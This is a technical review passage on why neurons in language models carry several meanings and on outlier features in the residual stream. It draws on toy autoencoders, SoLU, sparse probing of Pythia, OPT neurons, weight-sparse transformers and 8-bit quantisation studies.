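In Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, networks with more neurons had more single-meaning neurons. Lecomte and colleagues showed that features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. This result appeared first in a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, and then in a paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* Their network is another autoencoder, with *n* features and at least as many hidden neurons *m*. Only one feature is on at a time, and an L1 penalty of strength λ applies to the hidden activations.

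Let Wᵢ be the vector of weights from feature *i* to the neurons. Leaving out constant factors, and ignoring the other features for now, the size of each weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = (1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda .$$

The first term comes from the reconstruction error and grows with the weight, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow and the rest shrink. With λ = 0.01 and ‖Wᵢ‖² = 0.9, that threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.2 grows and one of 0.05 shrinks to zero. The threshold rises as ‖Wᵢ‖² approaches 1, which eliminates more weights until only one neuron, usually the one with the largest initial random weight, represents the feature.

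Two features can have the same largest neuron. For any pair the probability is 1/*m*, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, this gives 32,640/4,096, or about 8. Only about half of these lead to a shared neuron. If the two starting weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them is no longer represented by that neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature drives the neuron up and the other drives it down, and the ReLU on the output prevents interference between them. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about 4.

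| Neurons, for 256 features | Expected collisions | Expected shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 to 4,096 neurons, and the number of shared neurons closely matched this estimate. The last row extends the estimate beyond their experiments. Chance sharing becomes rare only when the number of neurons is on the order of the square of the number of features, far more than is needed to give each feature its own neuron.

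This result may not carry over to language models, because they don't usually have the L1 penalty that ties features to neurons in this network. Lecomte confirmed in a later comment that the penalty was strong enough to align features with neurons completely. The team suggested that activation functions or normalisation might create a similar winner-take-all process, and reported that noise in the neurons can also make features share neurons by chance. Noise is a plausible cause, since Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training small networks on noisy inputs is enough to make neurons fire rarely and specialise.

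Harmless sharing of this kind also requires a neuron whose output can be positive or negative. A ReLU neuron in a transformer's MLP can't go below zero, so two features can't use opposite signs of its output. The gated MLPs in Llama and many newer models do allow both signs. Lecomte and colleagues proposed that sharing can also be harmless when the two features never occur in the same context, because the network uses the context to tell them apart.

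A reader of the preliminary report objected that features never occurred together in the training data. If they sometimes did, features sharing a neuron would interfere with each other, and the reader expected sharing to become much rarer. The team replied that most unrelated features do occur together very rarely, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. For some features of text, the assumption that they never occur together is nearly exact. At any position in a text, only one two-word phrase can have just ended, so the features for "social security" and "prime factors" are never active at the same time.

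### Retraining with a different activation function

The activation function is the one toy cause on this list that researchers have tested by retraining across the mid-scale range. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function, GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x),$$

where the softmax runs over the neurons in a layer. Each neuron's output now depends on how it compares with the others. A feature that sits on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), comes through almost unchanged, as about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The same amount of activity spread over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its former length. The design therefore strengthens the incentive to put a feature on a single neuron.

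Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an extra LayerNorm (a step that rescales a vector to a standard size) after SoLU removed the gap. Elhage and colleagues then trained pairs of models, one with this combination and one without, at sizes from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had otherwise the same settings and almost the same loss, with differences equivalent to at most about a 5% change in model size.

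Evaluators judged a sample of 60 neurons from each ordinary model and its SoLU counterpart, at sizes of 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The evaluators, who were among the paper's authors, did not know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages on which it fired strongly and had a minute or two to decide whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers (50 billion parameters), the figures were 33% and 42%.

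Each model was about four times the size of the one before, so the 16- and 24-layer models had very roughly 0.8 and 3 billion parameters. Both are well inside the mid-scale range, and the effect persists in them. The apparent weakening at 50 billion parameters is uncertain, because with 60 neurons per model, the 9-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points. The difference between that gap and the 25-point gap in smaller models is less than two standard errors. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent subtler concepts that an evaluator can't recognise in two minutes, in which case the smaller gap would reflect a limit of the test.

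Part of the gain came from the extra LayerNorm rather than SoLU. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm and the old activation function scored about halfway between the model with neither change and the SoLU model.

### Features hidden in small activations

LayerNorm gives the same result if its whole input doubles or halves. The division inside the softmax scales all neurons by one common factor, so LayerNorm cancels it:

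$$\text{LN}(x\cdot\text{softmax}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\cdot e^{x}).$$

The competition between neurons therefore changes only the activations that evaluators looked at, which Elhage and colleagues recorded before the LayerNorm. It doesn't affect what the rest of the model receives. A feature spread over many neurons produces only weak activations before the LayerNorm, which can then restore the feature to full strength.

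They looked for such traces by comparing what made neurons fire before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron appeared to respond to "left" and "right", especially when describing parts of the body. One author sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description, and found many more that didn't after the LayerNorm, mostly where the neuron fired weakly. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the result agrees with the change in performance. Suppressing spread-out features made the models worse, and the step that could restore those features made them better again.

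Elhage and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for superposition, and as a warning that SoLU may hide some features while making others easier to read. They later lost confidence in their rating method. A neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and many when it fires weakly, and a design that promotes strong activations could make strong firing easier to interpret without affecting weak firing. The experiment shows that the activation function changes what strongly activates neurons in language models of this size, but not that SoLU produced more neurons with only one meaning.

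### Which features gain a neuron in larger models

Model size might also matter, since larger models have more neurons available for individual features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for over 100 known features in seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a feature is present. They limited each probe to at most *k* neurons and varied *k* from 256 down to 1. If a probe with a single neuron does nearly as well as one with 256, the feature has something close to its own neuron.

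On average, features became concentrated in fewer neurons as the models grew, but the average hides quite different trends.

| Kind of feature | From 70M to 6.9B | Explanation offered by Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about people; programming languages and some other contexts | More concentrated, some gaining a single neuron | Only larger models can afford neurons for these features |
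| Part of speech, compound words | Little change | Even small models learn them |
| Text in capitals | Less concentrated | One broad neuron splits into several narrower ones |

The idea of splitting is that a small model has one neuron for capitals, while a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting. A probe for capitals in general then needs several neurons, even though each one is more specialised. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern earlier in their SoLU models, where a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model seemed to be replaced by neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one. How specialised a neuron appears therefore depends on which features the researcher chooses to look for.

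This was a signature test, and the Pythia models differ in more than their number of neurons. The learning rate falls about eightfold between 70M and 6.9B, and in Jermyn and colleagues' toy model a lower learning rate alone reduced the number of single-meaning neurons. Larger models also give the probe more neurons to choose from, so the best one could improve with size for that reason alone. This can't fully explain the results, since those for parts of speech and compound words barely changed with size.

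A neuron can have a clear meaning in a mid-scale model and still have very little effect on its loss. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed one French neuron at zero, the loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70M model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The larger model has about 524,000 MLP neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so other neurons probably carry much of the same information.

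### Mixed neurons in the early layers

The compound words give the clearest example of neurons that each respond to several meanings. For each of 21 phrases, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that separated the phrase almost perfectly from other pairings of its words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. In Pythia 1B, the team could identify "social security" almost perfectly by adding the activations of three such neurons, because few other phrases activate all three.

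Most of these neurons are in early layers, where large negative biases also occur with large input weights. Gurnee and colleagues had predicted that pattern from an idealised model of superposition, and they interpreted it as a sign that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses more superposition than the rest. But in Jermyn and colleagues' network, a negative bias identified the neurons with one meaning. In both cases the bias filters out weak false signals, which is useful whether a neuron serves one feature or many, so bias alone isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of neuron in a trained language model.

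In the middle layers, the team found neurons that seemed to respond to just one context, such as French, code in the language Go or US patent documents. They do not claim that these neurons have a single meaning, because even a search of billions of tokens could miss a rare second meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, which may count as a second meaning.

### Dead neurons and token detectors

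OPT, a family of language models from Meta, uses ReLU, so its neurons output exactly zero when they don't fire. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT models with 125M to 66B parameters and recorded which neurons ever fired. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% never did. These dead neurons were in the first half of the network and were more common in larger models.

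Many of the live neurons in those layers were token detectors. Voita and colleagues defined a token detector as a neuron that fires at least 95% of the time when one of a handful of tokens appears, with those tokens accounting for at least 95% of its firings. The tokens are usually forms of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". Larger models had more detectors, but the 66B model's 5,351 were only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons, so specialisation this strict is still rare. Over 80% of the detectors write a vector to the residual stream that points away from the token that triggered them, which helps remove information about the current word before the model predicts the next one.

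Voita and colleagues suggest that both trends arise because early layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model has enough neurons to dedicate one to a pattern and leave others unused. Jermyn and colleagues' toy model also gains single-meaning neurons as it gets wider, but it produced idle neurons only at the highest learning rate, where some neurons ended up with large negative biases. Nobody retrained OPT with a different width or learning rate to find out which one matters, and its widest models lie far outside the mid-scale range.

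The 350M model is the exception in the family. It has no dead neurons, and its live neurons are much less selective. It also applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block, whereas the other models apply it before. The placement of LayerNorm may explain the difference, but one exceptional model isn't enough to show that it does.

Voita and colleagues ran a small retraining test on another kind of specialised neuron, which responds to a token's position rather than its content. In OPT-125M, ten neurons in the second layer switch on and off at regular intervals, and together they cover every position in the text. The team trained two new 125M models on a smaller set of text, one with the usual position signals in its input and one without. Both developed neurons that depend strongly on position, but only the model with the signals developed the regularly switching kind. Its checkpoint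 at 300,000 training batches had these neurons, but those at 50,000 and 150,000 did not. The larger models in the original OPT family lack them, even though they receive the same kind of position signals. The signals therefore seem to be necessary for these neurons at 125M but aren't sufficient at larger sizes, although one run of each kind is weak evidence.

### Forcing most weights to zero

A more drastic approach limits the number of connections. A neuron that takes input from only a few places has fewer ways to collect unrelated features. Jermyn and colleagues had tried to reduce the compute that wide layers need by fixing a random pattern of connections in advance, but the loss rose sharply. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead determined the connections during training. After every optimiser step, they set all but the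 largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they tightened the limit as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss low. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models with the same pretraining loss. In the quotation-mark task, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates its type. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string.

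Gao and colleagues found that, on ordinary code outside the task, some of the parts they examined had exactly one meaning and others didn't. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suspect that a little sharing may be useful to a model even under this constraint. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in dense models. The pretrained dense model used for comparison, Pythia 70M, is below the mid-scale range.

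There is no mid-scale version mainly because training one would take so much compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability. Pythia 410M took 2,540 GPU-hours to train, so a sparse counterpart would take between 254,000 and 2.5 million, at least three times what Pythia 12B took. Widening sparse models while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both their loss and their readability, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

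### Chance has not had a test at scale

No published experiment appears to have retrained a mid-scale language model with different starting weights, with an L1 penalty, or with and without dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) to count shared neurons. Work on larger models cites the collision account without testing it. For example, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) mentions it among the possible causes, then measures how much the most active 30% of neurons in GPT-2 overlap between categories of text. For positive and negative film reviews, the overlap was over 60%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 30%, so the result is well above chance, but neurons that are active on all film reviews would also produce it.

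The estimate also predicts how sharing should change with width. Each MLP layer has 2,048 neurons in Pythia 70M and 16,384 in Pythia 6.9B. If both models represented the same features, chance would produce an eighth as many shared neurons in the larger one. If the number of features grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the shared *fraction* would stay the same. Since nobody knows how many features either model represents, almost any trend could fit the estimate. The unrelated phrases that share neurons in Pythia don't show whether chance is the cause either. They never occur at the same time, as the collision account requires, but there are also far more phrases than neurons, so lack of room would force them to share anyway.

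Lecomte and colleagues suggested undoing a chance collision by copying the shared neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to each copy's input weights so that the copies differ, and training a bit longer. The hope is that each copy keeps one of the two features. This would take little compute even in a 7B model. But it is a flawed test of whether chance caused the collision, because the copy also gives the network an extra neuron, and a network that was short of neurons might also use it to separate the two features.

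Comparing random seeds would be more informative. If random initialisation decides which features share a neuron, the pairs should change from one seed to the next. If features share a neuron because they are rare, are related or never occur together, many of the same pairs should recur across seeds. The extra copies of Pythia that van der Wal and colleagues trained include 160M and 410M models, so this test needs no new training. Gong and colleagues found that separately trained small models have some of the same overlapping pairs, which counts against pure chance. However, they compared directions found by sparse autoencoders, and the collision account is about individual neurons.

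## Outlier features and the apparent threshold at 6.7 billion parameters

An MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from other directions. No activation function acts on the residual stream's coordinates this way, yet in many language models a few of those coordinates, called outlier features, have far larger values than the rest at most token positions. The best-known claim that a specialised unit appears only past a certain model size is about these features.

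Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported in *LLM.int8()* that outlier features spread to every layer at about 6.7 billion parameters. They were trying to run large models in less memory, not studying a toy model. In a blog post about the paper, Dettmers concluded that there are two types of transformer, and that researchers should not generalise from models below 6.7B to larger ones. If he is right, even a successful test in a 1B model would be weak evidence about a 7B model.

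### One large value and 8-bit rounding

Language models usually store each number in 16 bits. Storing it in 8 bits, a form of quantisation, halves the memory but leaves only the whole numbers from −127 to 127. The simplest method divides a vector by its largest absolute value, multiplies by 127 and rounds. Reversing the first two steps recovers an approximation of the vector. The gap between neighbouring possible values is therefore the largest absolute value divided by 127.

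In an example from Dettmers's post, if the largest value in the vector, in magnitude, is −2.11, the gap is 0.017. If the vector also contains an outlier of −67, the gap is 0.53, and any value closer to zero than about 0.26 becomes zero.

| Original value | Recovered without the outlier | Recovered with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
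| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |

A separate scale for each coordinate would protect the small values, but it doesn't fit the arithmetic. A layer computes sums of the form Σₖ xₖwₖ. If all the entries of *x* share one scale *s*, so that xₖ = *s*qₖ with whole numbers qₖ, then

$$\sum_k x_k w_k = s\sum_k q_k w_k ,$$

and the hardware can do the multiplication in 8 bits. A different scale for each *k* would stay inside the sum, and moving it into the weights would make them harder to round. Dettmers and colleagues instead separated out the few outlier coordinates and multiplied them in 16 bits. More than 99.9% of the values stayed in 8 bits, and the models lost almost no accuracy.

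Outliers can make a model less accurate when it is rounded to 8 bits, so researchers often use that loss of accuracy as an indirect measure of them. The measure is imperfect because rounding can also reduce accuracy for other reasons.

### Ten models and a jump

Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier feature if it reached an absolute value of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and 6% of the token positions. Other coordinates usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. The researchers examined ten released models: four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five models that Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. The last column gives the median absolute value of each model's most common outlier.

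| Model | Perplexity | Outlier coordinates | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| Fairseq 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| GPT-2 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| Fairseq 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Fairseq 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
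| GPT-J 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Fairseq 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Fairseq 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

The main text of "LLM.int8()" describes a sudden shift between 6B and 6.7B parameters, where the share of layers with outliers rises from 65% to 100% and the share of positions with outliers rises from 35% to 75%. This report uses the detailed figures in the paper's appendix, which are slightly lower for the 6B model. On a text of 2,048 tokens, the 6.7B model produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates.

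They also set the outlier coordinates, at most seven of them, to zero, which raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. A rise of that size would take a model from a perplexity of 13 to between 91 and 143. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised perplexity by only 0.1%. Removing the outliers also reduced the average of the largest attention weight from about 40% to about 20%.

These results show that large models depend heavily on a few coordinates, but the effect on attention isn't specific to large models. Removing the single outlier in GPT-2 117M cut the largest attention weight from 45% to 19%, a fall at least as big as in the 13B model (37% to 16%).

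### Is size responsible for the jump?

The models on either side of the jump, GPT-J at 6B and a Fairseq model at 6.7B, come from different developers. They differ in software, training data and some details of architecture, and any of these could explain the gap. Among the Fairseq models alone, the share of layers with outliers is 25% at 125M, 64% at the next size, 52% at 2.7B, and 100% at 6.7B and above. The rise to 100% could happen anywhere between 2.7B and 6.7B, and it could be gradual. There is also only one model of each size, so we can't tell how much the shares would vary between random seeds.

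The counting method could also exaggerate the jump. Suppose a coordinate has the values 4, 5, 7 and 8 in the four layers of a small model. Two of the layers reach the cut-off of 6. In a larger model where every value is 50% higher, all four do. The share of layers has doubled, although the values themselves have not changed suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues identified the same problem in all-or-nothing scoring.

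The definition also partly determines the low end of the curve. Dettmers and colleagues chose the thresholds of 25% of layers and 6% of positions to detect exactly one outlier in their smallest model. A coordinate whose magnitude passes 6 in fewer than 25% of layers doesn't count as an outlier, so no model with an outlier can score below 25%.

The team also doubted that size was the main factor. When they plotted the share of affected layers against perplexity instead of parameter count, they saw a smooth exponential rise as perplexity fell. They concluded that size is only one contributor to the outliers, along with factors such as the amount and quality of training data. The number of outlier coordinates fits this conclusion well. It never falls as perplexity improves, but it doesn't always rise with size, since the 1.5B GPT-2 model has fewer than the 1.3B Fairseq model. The share of affected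 layers fits less well. It stays between 52% and 64% as perplexity falls from 15.9 to 13.8, then reaches 100% at 13.3. Ten models are too few to show whether the share rises smoothly or jumps.

Later evidence also suggests that perplexity doesn't determine how badly rounding affects a model. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) followed training runs of models with up to 32B parameters. Loss and rounding error diverged once the learning rate began to decay, largely regardless of how much data the model had seen. They attribute rounding error to how the learning rate interacts with other training settings.

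Dettmers and colleagues rounded the Fairseq models to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each token's vector and each column of weights. Perplexity rose a lot at both ends of the size range, so the damage from rounding doesn't begin neatly at 6.7B either.

| Fairseq model | Original perplexity | After 8-bit rounding | Increase | With outliers kept in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 25.65 | 35.84 | 40% | 25.83 |
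| 1.3B | 15.91 | 16.82 | 6% | 15.93 |
| 2.7B | 14.43 | 14.98 | 4% | 14.44 |
| 6.7B | 13.30 | 14.13 | 6% | 13.24 |
| 13B | 12.45 | 16.48 | 32% | 12.45 |

Keeping the outliers in 16 bits repaired almost all the damage at both 125M and 13B, so these large values were already harmful in the smallest model. The steep drop in accuracy at 6.7B that made the threshold well known occurred in a separate family, Meta's OPT models.

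### The same kind of coordinate in BERT

A year earlier, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, had found outlier coordinates in much smaller models. They mainly studied BERT, a family of transformers that fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, which has a learned scale and bias for every coordinate. The team looked for coordinates whose scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, has two such coordinates, 308 and 381.

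They then set the scale and bias of the outlier coordinates to zero in every layer, which removes those coordinates from each layer's output.

| Model | Coordinates removed | Original loss | Loss without outliers | Loss without as many random coordinates | Perplexity multiplied by (outliers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 | 2 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 3.21 | 2.04 | 3 |
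| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 | 9 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 | 25 |

A ninefold perplexity is a rise of about 800%, in the middle of the range that Dettmers and colleagues reported for models about sixty times as large. The effect grows with size, but there is no sign of a size below which it disappears. BERT's outliers may have a different origin, because BERT predicts masked tokens rather than the next token and normalises at a different place in the layer. But the team also found the effect in a 770M GPT-2 model, which does predict the next token. Removing one coordinate raised that model's loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, whereas removing six made its perplexity more than 300 times as high.

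BERT's outliers also cause problems for 8-bit arithmetic. *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021) attributed the difficulty of rounding BERT-like models to large, structured outliers in the residual stream. *Outlier Suppression* (2022) found that coordinates 308 and 381 of a BERT model are large at almost every token and account for much of the rounding error.

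Which coordinates become outliers probably depends on chance. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published versions of BERT-base have outliers at different coordinates. They also trained BERT-medium from scratch. One outlier began to separate from the other coordinates after about 50,000 steps, whereas the published version has two outliers.

### Word frequency as a possible cause

In any language, a few words are extremely common and most are rare. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that this imbalance produces the outliers. In BERT-base and RoBERTa-base (a later model of the same type), the size of an outlier coordinate's value correlated with how common the token was in the training text. This correlation was much higher than for random coordinates, though it varied by layer.

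In a small follow-up test, the team trained three BERT-medium models, each with about 41 million parameters, from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. The first text had a separator token after every sentence. The second had one only after every 256 tokens, which made the separator about ten times rarer. The third was like the first, except that random rare tokens replaced many occurrences of common ones. The team then removed each model's outliers one at a time and measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

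| Training text | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens partly replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making the frequencies more even nearly removed the dependence on outliers, as the frequency account predicts. But replacing words at random also damages the text, and the model trained on it was worse overall. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. The second model is harder to explain with a simple frequency account. The separator had been one of the most common tokens, but making it much rarer left the model with an outlier that mattered more. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one important outlier relies on it more heavily.

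The team also found outliers in a transformer trained on images rather than words, so word frequency can't be the only cause. They found none in transformers for proteins and audio, which they attributed to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens.

The evidence from larger models is about what outliers do. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, some of which are just beyond the mid-scale range. A coordinate counted as an outlier if its median absolute value over 50,000 passages was among the top 1% of all values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers. Setting them to zero in Pythia 12B cut the accuracy of its next-token predictions from 43.0% to 34.3% and made it predict common words less often. In five of the eight models, the outliers acted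 like a constant push towards common tokens such as "the", which the other coordinates had to outweigh when a rarer word was correct.

OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and StableLM-12B did not follow this pattern. In OPT-13B, removing the outliers reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points. The effect in the other models was also the opposite of the effect in BERT, which predicted common words more often after Puccetti and colleagues removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of model or the way each team identified outliers. Most of the coordinates they studied are outliers only near the end of the network, so they are largely different units from the ones that Dettmers and colleagues found in every layer.

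The order of events in training also suggests that models don't need outliers to favour common words. After 500 steps, Pythia 12B had only one last-layer outlier but already predicted words like "the" and "and" too often. The number of outliers rose to 22 by step 3,000 and 38 by step 4,000, and removing them noticeably reduced accuracy only after that. The outliers seem to take over a function that the model already performed in another way. None of these studies retrained a mid-scale model on text with different word frequencies, so the frequency account remains causally untested at that size.

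### Retraining at 6 billion parameters

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on training settings in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*. They trained models at the AI company Cohere with one architecture and changed the settings one or two at a time. They began at 410M parameters, where 8-bit rounding did very little harm in any version, and then moved to 6B. They trained each 6B model from scratch for 75,000 steps.

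The experiments varied weight decay, dropout, gradient clipping (which scales a gradient down when it is unusually large) and the 16-bit number format, either fp16 or bf16. Bf16 can represent a much wider range of numbers than fp16, but less precisely. The table shows the change in accuracy over eight tasks after 8-bit rounding.

| Setting | Better choice | Worse choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, without clipping | 0.1: −0.09% | 0.001: −1.36% |
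| Gradient clipping, with decay of 0.001 | On: slight gain | Off: −1.36% |
| Dropout | None: slight gain | 0.8: −0.57% |
| Number format, with decay of 0.01 | bf16: slight gain | fp16: −1.73% |

The team then combined the better choices and fully trained models with 410M, 6B, 13B and 52B parameters. The 52B model, which is far above the mid-scale range, averaged 77.31 before rounding and 77.39 afterwards. OPT-66B, the nearest OPT model in size, lost about 42% on three of the same tasks.

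None of the 6B variants or fully trained models had any outlier features as Dettmers and colleagues define them. Ahmadian and colleagues then lowered the cut-off from 6 to 4.2, the value at which one coordinate qualified in their 410M model. The fully trained 6B model still had no outlier features. Among the 6B variants, only the one with fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01 had any. Six of its coordinates qualified, affecting about two thirds of the layers and positions.

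This is the strongest evidence against a threshold set by size, because models with 13B and 52B parameters did not develop outliers by the original definition. It also shows that training settings can affect outliers in models of the same size, although the team trained only one model per setting.

The experiment does not explain why Meta's models have such large outliers. The worst setting reduced accuracy by less than 2%, far from the collapse in OPT, and even the model trained with that setting had no outliers by the original definition. Some other difference between the Cohere and Meta models may be responsible, or several poor settings may have to occur together. The amount of training could also matter. At 75,000 steps, the variants had been trained on at most 39 billion tokens, and the loss from rounding was still growing. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023)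 also reports that outliers in transformers grow with longer training. All the Cohere models used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, which was identified as a cause of outliers in other experiments, so Adam doesn't always produce extreme ones.

Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, repeated the simple 8-bit test on six released models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-1 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B. Outliers seriously degraded only OPT-6.7B. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that fp16 is the cause, because Meta trained OPT with it and the developers of the other five models used bf16. But fp16 did comparatively little harm in the Cohere experiment, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models also differ in many other ways.

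LayerNorm doesn't fully explain OPT's outliers either. In BERT, unusually large learned LayerNorm scales help create the outliers. Ahmadian and colleagues found that every LayerNorm scale in OPT-6.7B equals 1, apparently by design, so the model's outliers must come from elsewhere in the network.

### What remains of the threshold

The claim combines three things: that outlier coordinates exist, that all layers use the same ones, and that their values are very large.

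Outliers exist and already affect predictions in models of about 100 million parameters, far below the apparent threshold of 6.7 billion. They are also common in newer models. Paglieri and colleagues saw one or two main outlier coordinates in each of their six models, including the five that rounding barely harmed. *OCGQuant* (2026) reports large values in a small, fixed set of coordinates in Llama 3 and Qwen3, and finds that their severity differs substantially between model families.

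The magnitude of outlier features depends more on model family than on model size. Within Meta's models it grows with size, from a median of 40 in the 6.7B Fairseq model to 58 at 13B, and Dettmers gives about 95 for OPT-66B. Across families, a smaller model can have larger values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a largest value of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7B OLMo model. The Qwen figure may come from massive activations, which are extreme values at only a few tokens, so these figures don't reliably compare outlier features.

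The claim of a threshold is best supported for coordination between layers, which is where Dettmers places the change in his post. He says that in models below 6.7B, the layers don't all use the same outlier coordinate. Results from the Fairseq models support a shift towards shared coordinates somewhere between 2.7B and 6.7B. The shift isn't general, since BERT-base uses the same two coordinates in at least half of its layers at only 110M, and Cohere's larger models have no such coordinates. The evidence therefore supports a change in one family of models, but not a division of all transformers into two types.

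The Pythia models could help separate the effect of size from that of perplexity without any new training. Researchers could take an early checkpoint of the 6.9B model with the same perplexity as the finished 2.8B model and compare the outliers in the two. If size has an effect beyond perplexity, more layers should share the same outlier coordinates in the 6.9B model. If only perplexity matters, the outliers in the two models should be similar. Recording the values in each layer, not just whether they pass 6, would also show whether the change is sudden.

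## The optimiser as a cause of coordinate-aligned outliers

Ahmadian and colleagues varied several training settings but not the optimiser, which other researchers suspect of causing outliers. These researchers argue mathematically that, apart from the normalisation step, nothing in a transformer's design would make one residual-stream coordinate larger than the others, so something in training probably does.

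### Why no coordinate should stand out

As in an MLP without an activation function, the weights can undo a rotation of the residual stream. Suppose we rotate the stream's vector *h* with a rotation matrix R. If we also replace each matrix W_in that reads from the stream with W_in Rᵀ, and each matrix W_out that writes to it with R W_out, every layer receives the same numbers as before, because RᵀR is the identity matrix:

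$$(W_{\text{in}}R^{\top})(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h .$$

The rotated model has the same loss on every text, so the loss favours no particular set of axes.

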